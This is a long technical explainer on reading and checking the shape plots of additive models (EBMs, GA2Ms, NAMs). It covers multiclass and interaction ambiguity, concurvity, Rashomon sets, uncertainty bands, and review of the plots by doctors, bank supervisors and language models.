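The simplest case is a constant moved from one curve to another. Centring the curves removes this ambiguity but makes the plot depend on the population used. If the bank expands into a town where people have heavier debts and centres the same model on the new applicants, the debt curve moves down and the intercept moves up, while every prediction stays the same. A contribution of +0.9 therefore means 0.9 above the curve's average for the applicants used in centring.

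### More than two classes

Suppose the bank wants to predict which of three things will happen to a loan: repayment, late payment or default. The model now has three curves for each feature, one per outcome. It adds up the contributions for each outcome to get the sums F1, F2 and F3, and the probability of outcome k is

P(k) = e^(Fk) / (e^F1 + e^F2 + e^F3)

Suppose that moving from a low to a high debt ratio adds 1 to the sum for repayment, 2 to the sum for late payment and 3 to the sum for default. All three curves rise, but if the outcomes were equally likely at the low ratio, the probability of repayment falls from 0.333 to 0.090 and that of late payment falls to 0.245, while that of default rises to 0.665. Subtracting 2 from all three curves at the high ratio changes the increases to −1, 0 and +1 but leaves the probabilities the same, because the common factor cancels. The modeller can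 add any function of debt to all three debt curves without changing the predictions.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, draw six toy models with three classes and one feature. All six make identical predictions, in which class A becomes steadily more likely and classes B and C less likely, but their curves look very different. The curves all rise in the first model, all fall in the second, and some rise and some fall in the third. In the fourth, two of the three fall before all three rise. The fifth has a big drop in the middle, and the sixth oscillates. Someone reading the third plot would probably conclude, wrongly, that B was becoming more likely too.

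A two-class model normally avoids this because it has only one curve per feature, and the probability rises exactly where the curve does. Zhang and colleagues want the same to hold with more classes, so they propose two axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** For every feature i, class k and value v, the slope of the curve must not have the opposite sign to the average slope of that class's log-probability: f'ik(v) × E[∂ log P(k)/∂xi | xi = v] ≥ 0. The average is over all cases with that value of the feature.
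- **Smoothness.** Among all models with the same predictions, the curves must have the smallest possible total Σ V(fik) over features and classes. For a continuous feature, V(f) is the integral of f'(x)² plus the square of each jump. For a discrete feature, it is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values.

In the monotonicity axiom, "slope" also covers the size of a jump, or the difference between one discrete value and the next.

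Their correction, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), finds a function to add to all of a feature's curves. It works out the slope of that function separately at each value of the feature:

1. Calculate the average slope of each class's log-probability at that value.
2. Average the slopes of the curves across the classes. Subtracting this average from every curve's slope would make the curves as smooth as possible.
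3. Work out the limits that monotonicity sets. The amount subtracted can't be more than the smallest slope among the classes that are becoming more likely, or less than the largest slope among those becoming less likely.
4. If the average lies outside these limits, subtract the nearer limit instead.
5. Once every value has a slope, add the slopes up along the axis to get the function, and add it to every class's curve.

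The limits never contradict each other, because a class with a steeper curve always has a faster-growing log-probability.

Suppose that at some debt ratio, every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of repaying, a 5 per cent chance of paying late and a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, and the curves for these outcomes have slopes of 0, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. Each outcome's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its curve's slope minus the probability-weighted average of all three slopes, which is 0.06 here. The rates are −0.06, +0.14 and +0.94. Subtracting the unweighted average, 0.4, would give slopes of −0.4, −0.2 and +0.6, so the late-payment curve would fall while late payment was becoming more likely. API subtracts 0.2, which gives slopes of −0.2, 0 and +0.8.

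No set of curves in this example satisfies both axioms as written, because the rejected slopes are smoother, with squares that add up to 0.56 against 0.68. API gives priority to monotonicity and then makes the curves as smooth as that allows. The late-payment curve still ends up flat where the probability is rising, which the monotonicity axiom permits. That axiom also concerns only the average case. An applicant at the same debt ratio with a 60 per cent chance of default and a 20 per cent chance of each other outcome would become less likely to pay late as her debt rose, because the weighted average slope for her is 0.64.

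Zhang and colleagues tried API on a model of nearly four million US births in 2011, with twelve outcomes: survival, ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. In the usual display, which shows each cause relative to survival, the risk from all eleven causes seemed to fall as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the causes didn't differ more. The curves looked alike partly because a cause's curve goes up whenever survival becomes less likely, even if that cause is no more common. After the correction, the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in an accident, and the risk from congenital malformations peaked at 1,500 grams.

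### Effects that move between curves and heat maps

Pairwise interactions cause a similar problem even when the model predicts a single quantity. Suppose a risk score is 1 for applicants with both a low income and a high debt ratio, and 0 for everyone else. With x1 = 1 for a low income and x2 = 1 for a high debt ratio, the function is f = x1 · x2. Suppose also that half the applicants have a low income, half have a high debt ratio, and the two are independent.

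The bank could plot this as two flat curves and a heat map with a single coloured square. Or it could start from the averages. The mean score is 0.25. Applicants with a low income average 0.5 and the rest average 0, so the income curve is +0.25 for the first group and −0.25 for the second. The debt curve has the same two values, and the heat map gets what is left:

| Income | Debt ratio | Mean | Income curve | Debt curve | Heat map | Score |
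|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Low | Not high | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Not low | High | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Not low | Not high | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

Both sets of plots describe the same model, but the officer would draw different conclusions from them. She would conclude from the flat curves that debt has no effect of its own, and from the second set that a high debt ratio raises the score by 0.5 on average.

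Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, argue for always using the second form. They define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can account for. Their *purification* procedure converts any model made of steps into this form:

1. Average each row of the heat map, weighting each square by the share of cases in it. Subtract the average from the row and add it to the curve of the feature that the rows represent.
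2. Do the same with the columns and the other curve.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then centre the curves and move their averages into the intercept.

In the example, the low-income row averages 0.5 and the other row averages 0. After these averages are moved to the income curve, the columns average +0.25 and −0.25, and these averages are moved to the debt curve. One pass is enough here because the four squares have equal weight. In tests with unequal random weights, the first pass still moved nearly everything that needed to move.

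The purified curves depend on the weights, which come from the population. If 90 per cent of applicants had a high debt ratio, the purified income curve for the same function would be +0.45 and −0.45. The plotted gap between low and other incomes would grow from 0.5 to 0.9, although no prediction had changed. Lengerich and colleagues compared three weightings: a uniform distribution, the training data's distribution and a blend of the two. In models trained to imitate COMPAS, the choice of weighting noticeably changed the strength of some effects. They conclude that nobody should interpret an effect before specifying the data distribution.

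Purification can remove some absurd readings. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the purified map did not. EBMs have less to purify because they fit the curves before the interactions. In an EBM for intensive-care patients, purification hardly changed the age curve but significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Some purified curves are more jagged because the heat maps had been hiding noise. They may take more effort to read, even though they describe the model better.

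GAMI-Net tries to keep the effects apart during training. For each curve hj and each heat map fjk that uses the same feature, Yang and colleagues add a *marginal clarity* penalty to the training error:

λ × |(1/n) Σ hj(xj) fjk(xj, xk)|

The sum is over the n training cases. If half of the income effect stayed in the heat map, the curve would be ±0.125, the map would contain a matching ±0.125, and the penalty would be 0.0156λ. The penalty is zero in the purified version. On data about 45,211 bank customers, raising λ to 0.1 reduced the overlap with little change in accuracy.

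This condition is weaker than purity. The version with flat curves would also have a penalty of zero, because every product would be zero. More generally, the map only has to be uncorrelated with the curve that training found, so it could contain a U-shaped effect of debt if the debt curve were a straight line. GAMI-Net makes this less likely by fitting the curves first. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) uses a stricter *sum-to-zero* condition, which leaves only one way to divide a function into curves and maps. SHAP values are then easy to compute from the parts.

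### When one feature can stand in for another

In all these cases the model stays the same and only its plots change. But different models often fit about equally well. For example, methods with nearly equal accuracy gave different estimates of the effect of race on predicted reoffending, and three additive models of the census data gave different curves for capital gain.

A common cause is *concurvity*. Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define its perfect form as follows. Take the functions that the model is able to use as curves. The features have perfect concurvity if there is a constant c and a set of such functions g1 to gp, not all of them zero on the data, with

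c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + ... + gp(xp) = 0

for every case. The modeller can then add any multiple of these functions to the fitted curves without changing a single prediction on the data. Real features usually satisfy the equation only approximately, so the fit changes slightly.

One of their examples has a feature x1 that follows a bell curve around zero, a second feature x2 = |x1|, and an outcome equal to x2. The two features have a correlation of zero, so a table of correlations would not reveal the dependence. But |x1| − x2 is always zero, so x2, |x1| and 3|x1| − 2x2 all fit perfectly. On the last model's plots, x2 seems to lower the outcome. The three models give different predictions for a new case that breaks the old pattern. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, they predict 2, 1 and −1, respectively.

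*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that under concurvity, an estimated curve can contain an arbitrary multiple of such a function, so it is a biased estimate of the feature's effect. Ordinary data can have a milder form of the problem. In the California housing data that Siems and colleagues use, the number of households in a district correlates strongly with the total number of bedrooms, so a model could shift part of one feature's contribution to the other's curve and make almost the same predictions.

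Zhang, Martinelli and John use simulated data with seven features. The outcome is

y = 2x1² + x5³ + 2 sin(x6) + noise

so only x1, x5 and x6 affect it directly. However, x5 is itself x3² plus a little noise, so a curve close to x3⁶ can replace x5³. They trained NAMs on different sets of features, five times each:

| Features used | Average test error |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| x1, x5, x6 | 0.528 |
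| x1, x3, x6 | 0.539 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could be expected to have an error much below that, and all three are close to it. The difference in error between the two small models is about as large as the variation between training runs. Yet one has a curve for x5 and the other has a curve for x3, which doesn't affect the outcome if x5 and x6 stay fixed.

Zhang, Martinelli and John suggest that a single well-defined model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need its behaviour to be predictable. They think it may be unsafe to rely on one small set of features when trying to learn about the data. They also complain that papers often present fitted curves as if they showed how the real world works.

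### Penalising correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues try to reduce concurvity by adding λR to the training error, where R is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

R = Σ |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| / (p(p − 1)/2)

The sum is over all pairs of the p features. With three features whose contributions have correlations of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, R is 0.3. If R is zero, no set of non-zero contributions can cancel out, because uncorrelated quantities can't be combinations of one another.

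They tested the penalty on Californian house prices by training 60 NAMs with it and 60 without, each from a different random start. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both were small, and the importance of each feature generally varied less between runs. The penalty raised the average test error from about 0.58 to 0.64.

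The penalty makes the plots easier to interpret as an account of the model, since the officer no longer has to look for curves that cancel out. It is less clear whether it brings the plots closer to the truth. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, the penalty pushed it to use just one, and which one depended on the random start. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the model more often picked the one that really mattered, though not always. In the housing models, longitude and latitude each tended to be important in some runs and unimportant in others.

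Sometimes the true contributions are correlated. If low income and high debt both raise the risk of default, and often occur together, the penalty pushes the model away from the right curves. This may partly explain the larger error on house prices.

Zhang, Martinelli and John object that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. Their example is the function min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2, where the features have a correlation of 0.9. As λ increased, the two curves of a NAM became less correlated but stayed nonlinearly dependent, so it was still hard to say what each feature contributed. The example with x2 = |x1| supports their objection, since the penalty reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, but one contribution was still roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang, Martinelli and John suggest also penalizing nonlinear dependence, but when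 two features carry nearly the same information, this may just flatten one of the curves.

### Looking at all the good models

A modeller can study the *Rashomon set* instead of forcing training to choose one model. This set contains every model in a class that predicts about as well as the best one. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the world produces so many good models, and a large set is likely to include simple ones.

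*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, by Chudi Zhong and colleagues, shows how to approximate the set of good additive models with step-shaped curves. Each model is a list of step heights. Its loss combines the errors on a yes-or-no outcome with penalties for large contributions and for the number of steps. A model belongs to the set if its loss is at most θ, for example 1 per cent above the minimum.

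For a fixed choice of steps, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the models below θ form a rounded region around the best one. Zhong and colleagues approximate this region with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse:

(ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of step heights, c is the ellipsoid's centre, and the matrix Q sets its width in each direction. The method starts from the best model and the curvature of the loss around it. It then adjusts c and Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible, with a penalty whenever a model drawn from inside it has a loss above θ.

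The width of the ellipsoid shows concurvity. Suppose two similar features have one adjustable step each, the minimum loss is 0.400 and θ is 0.404. If the sum of the two heights changes by s and their difference by d, the loss rises by 0.1s² + 0.001d². The sum can therefore change by only 0.2 before the loss exceeds θ, but the difference can change by 2. The data closely determine the combined effect of the two features but barely constrain their separate curves.

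Finding one ellipsoid took 300 to 1,100 seconds in the tests. To explore models with fewer steps, Zhong and colleagues merge neighbouring steps, which amounts to slicing the ellipsoid. A slice is another ellipsoid and takes less than a thousandth of a second to calculate. A user can then do several things with the result:

- **Find the range of a feature's importance.** In data on diabetes, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model.
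- **Look for a good model with a monotone curve.** The diabetes curve for blood pressure jumped near 60, and the program found a good model without the jump in 0.04 seconds.
- **Edit a curve.** If the edited model falls outside the set, the program finds the closest one inside. When a user tried to remove the blood-pressure jump by raising the step to its left, the closest good model kept a small jump.
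- **Check a sudden change.** In an intensive-care model, the curve for the oxygen ratio dipped sharply near 330. Out of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, but in some of the others the curve jumped upwards instead.

The 70 per cent share depends on θ and on drawing models evenly from the ellipsoid, so it is not the probability that the dip is real. It is more useful to know that good models disagree about the direction. They disagree because only about one patient in 8,000 falls in that interval, and the curve's height there therefore barely affects the loss.

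There are very many ways to choose the steps, and Zhong and colleagues don't know how a person could take in all the resulting sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that list the good models from methods that describe the extremes of the set, and puts this approach in the second group. Listing works for small decision trees, and Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cut the time and memory that listing needs by orders of magnitude while still finding almost all of the good models.

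*CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the idea to several classes of model at once and measures how much their predictions vary. That measure is useful to an applicant who wants to know whether another good model would have given her a different prediction. It wouldn't reveal most of the trouble with concurvity, where the models give nearly every applicant the same prediction but have different curves.

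### Uncertainty bands

A shaded band around a curve also suggests that other curves were possible. For EBMs, the band usually comes from the bootstrap, which means resampling the data many times, refitting the model each time and seeing how much the curves vary. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, found that the resulting bands can be far too narrow. They propose a version of the EBM that averages its trees instead of adding them up, which makes the curves settle towards a known formula. They use this formula to calculate how much each curve would vary between datasets, instead of refitting the model repeatedly.

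They compared the two methods on simulated data with 1,000 cases, where they knew the true function. A 95 per cent band should contain the truth 95 per cent of the time.

| Features | Bootstrap: coverage | Bootstrap: width | New method: coverage | New method: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.0% | 0.39 | 95.1% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 37.3% | 0.55 | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| 15 | 45.3% | 0.68 | 94.5% | 3.52 |
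| 20 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 94.8% | 3.90 |

The ordinary EBM predicted better, with an error of 0.51 against 0.66 for five features, so the problem was its bands, not its fit. These figures are for the whole prediction, but in a simulation with four features, the bands for single curves also had good coverage.

Such a band covers the true curve if the truth is additive. To show where the curve might lie after the bank retrains on new data, Fang and colleagues widen the band by a factor of √2, because both the old and the new curve are uncertain. Their theory also limits how far features may overlap. The version in the table requires features distinct enough that their trees don't smooth the data in nearly the same way, so the guarantee weakens as concurvity increases.

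The bands for NAMs have a related weakness. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) calculates a band for each curve with an approximation that treats the feature networks as independent. In effect, each band shows how far one curve could move while the others stay fixed. For two straight-line effects whose features have a correlation of 0.9, the correct band would be about 2.3 times as wide. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines a similar calculation with the variation between several separately trained networks. This should capture some of what the approximation misses, since the networks may divide an effect between two features differently.

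Even a correct band doesn't account for features missing from the model. Suppose people who lose their jobs run up debts and also default more often, and the bank doesn't record job losses. The debt curve then includes part of the effect of losing a job. Data from more applicants would narrow the band around that same curve, but the officer still wouldn't know how an applicant's risk of default would change if she paid off her debt.

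## Checking curves against expert knowledge

Statistics can show how closely the data determine a curve, but not whether the curve makes sense. For that, modellers need people who know the subject to look at the plots. The check has four steps:

1. Before seeing a plot, the expert writes down what it should look like: the direction of the effect, its rough size, and any thresholds where it should change, such as the level at which doctors start a treatment.
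2. She looks at the curve together with its uncertainty band and a histogram of the data.
3. She looks for an explanation of each difference between the curve and her notes, and tests it.
4. She keeps, edits or removes the term, and records why.

Suppose the loan officer expects risk to rise with the debt ratio, but the curve falls by 0.3 above a ratio of 0.9. If only 12 of the bank's 10,000 past applicants had ratios that high, the fall is probably noise. If 800 did, she needs another explanation. Perhaps the bank lends to people with that much debt only when a relative guarantees the loan.

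### The pneumonia model

The standard example of such a check began in the mid-1990s, when a US project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned if-then rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

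The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent patients with asthma home when they needed intensive care.

The project could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. It rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned. It chose logistic regression instead, in which the asthma weight was easy to change by hand.

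Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to data on 14,199 of these patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 heat maps, and its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It too learned the asthma pattern. Its plots also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they also got care earlier. The 1990s project had missed both of these patterns. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about this work, says the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain.

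The age curve was harder to judge. It is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For an otherwise average patient, this takes the risk of death from about 9 to about 15 per cent. Three details stand out:

- **A small jump at 67.** The error bars are fairly narrow here, so the jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor.
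- **A jump at 86.** Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of fitting. The error bars are wider here.
- **A drop above 100.** There are very few patients this old, and the error bars are consistent with a flat curve. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably not real, though people who live this long may be unusually robust.

One proposed repair for the asthma term is to delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another, adding a feature for the treatment and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. This is more principled than redrawing the term by hand, but it works only if enough asthmatic patients went without intensive care for the data to show how they fared.

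### Sorting the surprises

Most surprises have one of four explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Example | How to test it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | In a sepsis model, risk is lowest about five breaths a minute below the "normal" rate, because healthy people breathe more slowly than the official range suggests | Compare with other studies | Keep |
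| Confounding | Asthma seems to protect pneumonia patients | Find out how these patients were treated | Edit or remove, if the model will guide treatment |
| Data artefact | The heart-rate curve is flat from 40 to 120 | Look at the raw records | Correct the data and refit |
| Noise | Risk of death drops above age 100 | Refit on other samples | Smooth or flatten |

The pneumonia data contained no patients with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. For 91 per cent of patients the database listed a rate of zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that it was presumed normal. A doctor who saw only the curve, without a histogram showing the gap, might have concluded that heart rate doesn't matter within the normal range, which is plausible but which no data supported.

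A surprise can fit more than one row. The jump at 86 could be confounding or noise, and Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether it persists. The right response also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for an insurer, who needs to know how many patients die under the care they normally get.

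### What doctors made of the plots

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether doctors could do this kind of review. They trained a GA2M to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and showed eight of its 68 plots to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. Two of the four curves and two of the four heat maps contradicted medical knowledge, and the rest followed it.

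The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91 per cent of the time. They also judged statements about each plot, such as whether risk rises above 15 breaths a minute, and got 83 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each plot came with three to five statements, so a doctor whose mistakes were independent would get every statement right for only about half the plots. The doctors' median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret the plots, but warn that they may overestimate how well they do.

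The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would include each plot's term in the model, and their answers hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.01. Some doctors accepted most terms and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only terms that matched their medical knowledge. The final model would therefore depend heavily on which doctor reviewed it. The doctors might have agreed more if the plots had been fuller. To keep the plots simple, the researchers had left out the histograms and uncertainty bands, so the doctors couldn't tell whether a dip was based on a few patients or hundreds.

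The study also shows how correlated features complicate a review. The model had one curve for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and separate curves for the component scores. A doctor had to read all the curves together to learn how the model used a patient's level of consciousness.

Some of the same researchers later had doctors review a model and remove terms from it. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable 3-day Intensive Care Unit Readmission Prediction*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2021) used this approach with an EBM that predicted which patients would return to intensive care within three days. According to Hegselmann (2022), the model performed as well as the best black boxes. That suggests the review reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, but not that the doctors removed the right terms. Given how little the twelve doctors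 agreed, another team might well have removed different ones.

### Editing a curve

Removing a whole term is excessive if only part of its curve looks wrong. With GAM Changer, the interactive editing tool, a user can select part of a curve and draw a straight line across it, flatten it, move it up or down, make it monotone or delete its effect. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how physicians on the research team used the tool on two models.

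One model predicted which children in a hospital needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its temperature curve peaked at 96°F, but a child at 95°F should be at least as ill, so a physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip because it could make a sick child look healthier.

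The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though most of those readings were probably errors. For sepsis, a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate-cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there. These edits therefore reflect the physician's values as well as medical facts.

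The other model was for pneumonia. The team deleted the asthma effect, smoothed the age curve's jump in the late eighties and removed its drop above 100. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, or two more errors, but that is a fairly large share of the 28 patients it affected. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an edit, and GAM Changer also reports accuracy for the affected cases alone. It also showed that these patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

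Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged, which can make predictions less accurate when features are correlated. Suppose the curve for number of loans has an odd rise of 0.5, but the predictions are accurate because a matching fall in the curve for number of credit accounts cancels it out for nearly every applicant. If the officer flattens only the rise, the plot looks better, but the predicted log-odds become 0.5 too low for nearly every applicant in that range.

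Dropping a feature and retraining may be worse than deleting its term from the trained model. Suppose a model gives −0.3 for asthma and −0.1 for chronic lung disease. Deleting the asthma term leaves a patient who has both with −0.1. If the hospital instead retrains without the asthma feature, the lung-disease term may move to −0.25, because it now stands in for asthma. This brings back much of the dangerous pattern and extends it to people with lung disease who never had asthma. The risk is practical, since several data scientists told Wang and colleagues that they normally fix strange curves by changing the features or the training settings.

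Data scientists also disagreed about edits when Wang and colleagues asked seven of them to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. The predicted chance of repayment went up as the ratio of debt to income rose from 0 to 3 per cent. Five participants found this sensible, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they wanted a monotone curve and the other because they did not want to penalise people for having no debt. Of the other three, one kept the pattern and one wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that anyone could use such a tool to add whatever relationship they liked.

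### The check in bank supervision

In the United States, bank supervisors call the wider version of this check an assessment of *conceptual soundness*. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), in April to replace guidance from 2011. Assessors examine and document a model's design, including its assumptions, data and qualitative judgments, and how it was built and tested. For some models, the agencies consider interpretability measures, or comparison with other models, more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

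The guidance also describes *effective challenge*, a critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A loan officer who reviews her own manager's curves may have the expertise but not the independence. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies recommend testing that judgment by comparing the model's output with real outcomes, which would be a sensible check on an edited debt curve.

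The guidance isn't binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text doesn't specify how to read a shape plot or how many people should do it, so a bank has to set its own standard.

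The guidance covers EBMs but not generative AI, so if a bank asks a language model to review its EBM, only the EBM is covered. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative ones.

### Language models as inspectors

Language models are appealing for checking curves because they contain some knowledge of most subjects and can be run on any number of plots. An EBM's curve is also easy to include in a prompt, since it is a list of intervals and scores. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model one at a time, asked for a summary of each, and then used the summaries to get a ranked list of surprises.

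Several patterns on GPT-4's list deserve attention. Some albumin readings were negative, which is impossible. Risk fell at extremely high heart rates, and at creatinine levels above about 5, which GPT-4 suggested might reflect more aggressive care or a shortage of data. GPT-4 also flagged the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, but this is not very surprising, because dangerously low blood pressure is common in patients who are about to die.

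When asked for the risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found the right contribution, +0.29, but left out the intercept and converted the contribution directly to a probability of 57.2 per cent. The death rate in the data was 10.86 per cent, so the figure for an otherwise average patient should be about 14 per cent. Lengerich and colleagues marked the answer as correct. Many data scientists also confuse a term's score with the model's prediction, so a second reader might not catch the mistake.

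The earlier GPT-3.5 listed five surprises in a pneumonia model, each with a plausible explanation, although nobody had given it the model. GPT-4 said that it could not see a model.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested GPT-4 on simpler skills. It read 64 of 75 values correctly, found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves and recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves. It also called 9 of 50 non-monotone curves monotone, though most of those 9 were nearly monotone.

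The researchers changed some of the curves to test whether GPT-4 was reading them or repeating what it already knew. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the scores for men and women. GPT-4 described the swapped scores and called them counterintuitive. They also turned the curves of a flower-classification model upside down. GPT-4 described these curves accurately but did not identify them as wrong, which an inspector also has to do. It added only a general recommendation to consult experts.

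### Searching for planted flaws

The most direct test of an inspector is to plant flaws in a model and count how many turn up. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with a much newer language model, GPT-6 Astra. They trained logistic regressions, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks on data from a large stroke trial, and made 24 copies with one flaw each. A flaw was one of three kinds:

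- a group of patients whose log-odds were 1.0 too low
- a known risk factor with its effect reversed
- a sudden step of 1.0 up or down in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke

GPT-6 Astra could only send invented patients to a model and get predictions back, without seeing any curves. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model in which Liu and Yang had planted the smallest reversal. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first.

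The rest of the list was less reliable. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems against the models, and 60 per cent of those failed the check. A reported step passed if the curve jumped by an average of at least 0.25 in the stated direction. Most of the problems that failed were real but too small to pass, while the researchers could not find 15 per cent of all the checkable problems in the model. EBMs had 22.5 reported problems per run and logistic regressions had 1.5, largely because an EBM's curves are made of steps. More problems were reported for models with no planted flaw than for models with one.

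GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for random pairs of features. The models had evidently learned a lot of noise, and an accurate description of a curve includes that noise. This is a good reason to test an unexpected relationship on new data before trying to explain it.

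The result also complicates the case for readable models, because the auditor found every planted flaw in the neural networks and boosted trees and missed only one, in a logistic regression. For large flaws of known kinds, querying a black box enough times may work as well as looking at curves. But the prompt had named the three kinds of problem, and a script written to look for them found all 24. Neither result is much evidence about flaws that nobody has thought of, such as the asthma effect before the 1990s.

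The data scientists who explored the census model did worse and missed most of its flaws. The comparison is rough, because they had other tasks and nobody had told them what kinds of flaws to expect.

### Curves that look right

An expert who questions only the curves that surprise her will miss errors that match her expectations. For example, if the bank's debt curve includes part of the effect of losing a job, it is too steep. But it still rises as the officer expected, so she has no reason to question it. She is more likely to notice the error if she writes down the size of the effect she expects as well as its direction.

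Researchers sometimes treat agreement between a model's curves and expert knowledge as evidence of interpretability. Cui, Fritz and colleagues (2019) predicted complications after surgery in *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support*. They called their model's interpretability good because the results had "high face validity", meaning that the results looked right. But a curve can look right because the model has learned something true, because the model shares the expert's mistake, or because a constraint forced the curve into that shape.

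An expert who is good at explaining surprising curves can also accept one that is wrong. Caruana and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for each feature of the age curve, including why risk unexpectedly stops rising above 85. They presented these explanations as guesses and proposed ways to test some of them, but a busier reviewer might accept them untested. GPT-3.5 generated explanations for surprises that did not exist, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a pattern is real.

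The study by Hegselmann and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. The doctors' answers to questions about the plots were about as accurate when the plots contradicted medical knowledge as when they followed it, so the doctors' expectations don't seem to have distorted what they saw. They had more trouble deciding what to do about the contradictions.

A bank could test the officer's review with the method that Bordt and colleagues used on GPT-4. Before she reviews thirty curves, a colleague turns three of them upside down and records which ones. If she approves any of the three, the bank has reason to doubt her approval of the other twenty-seven.
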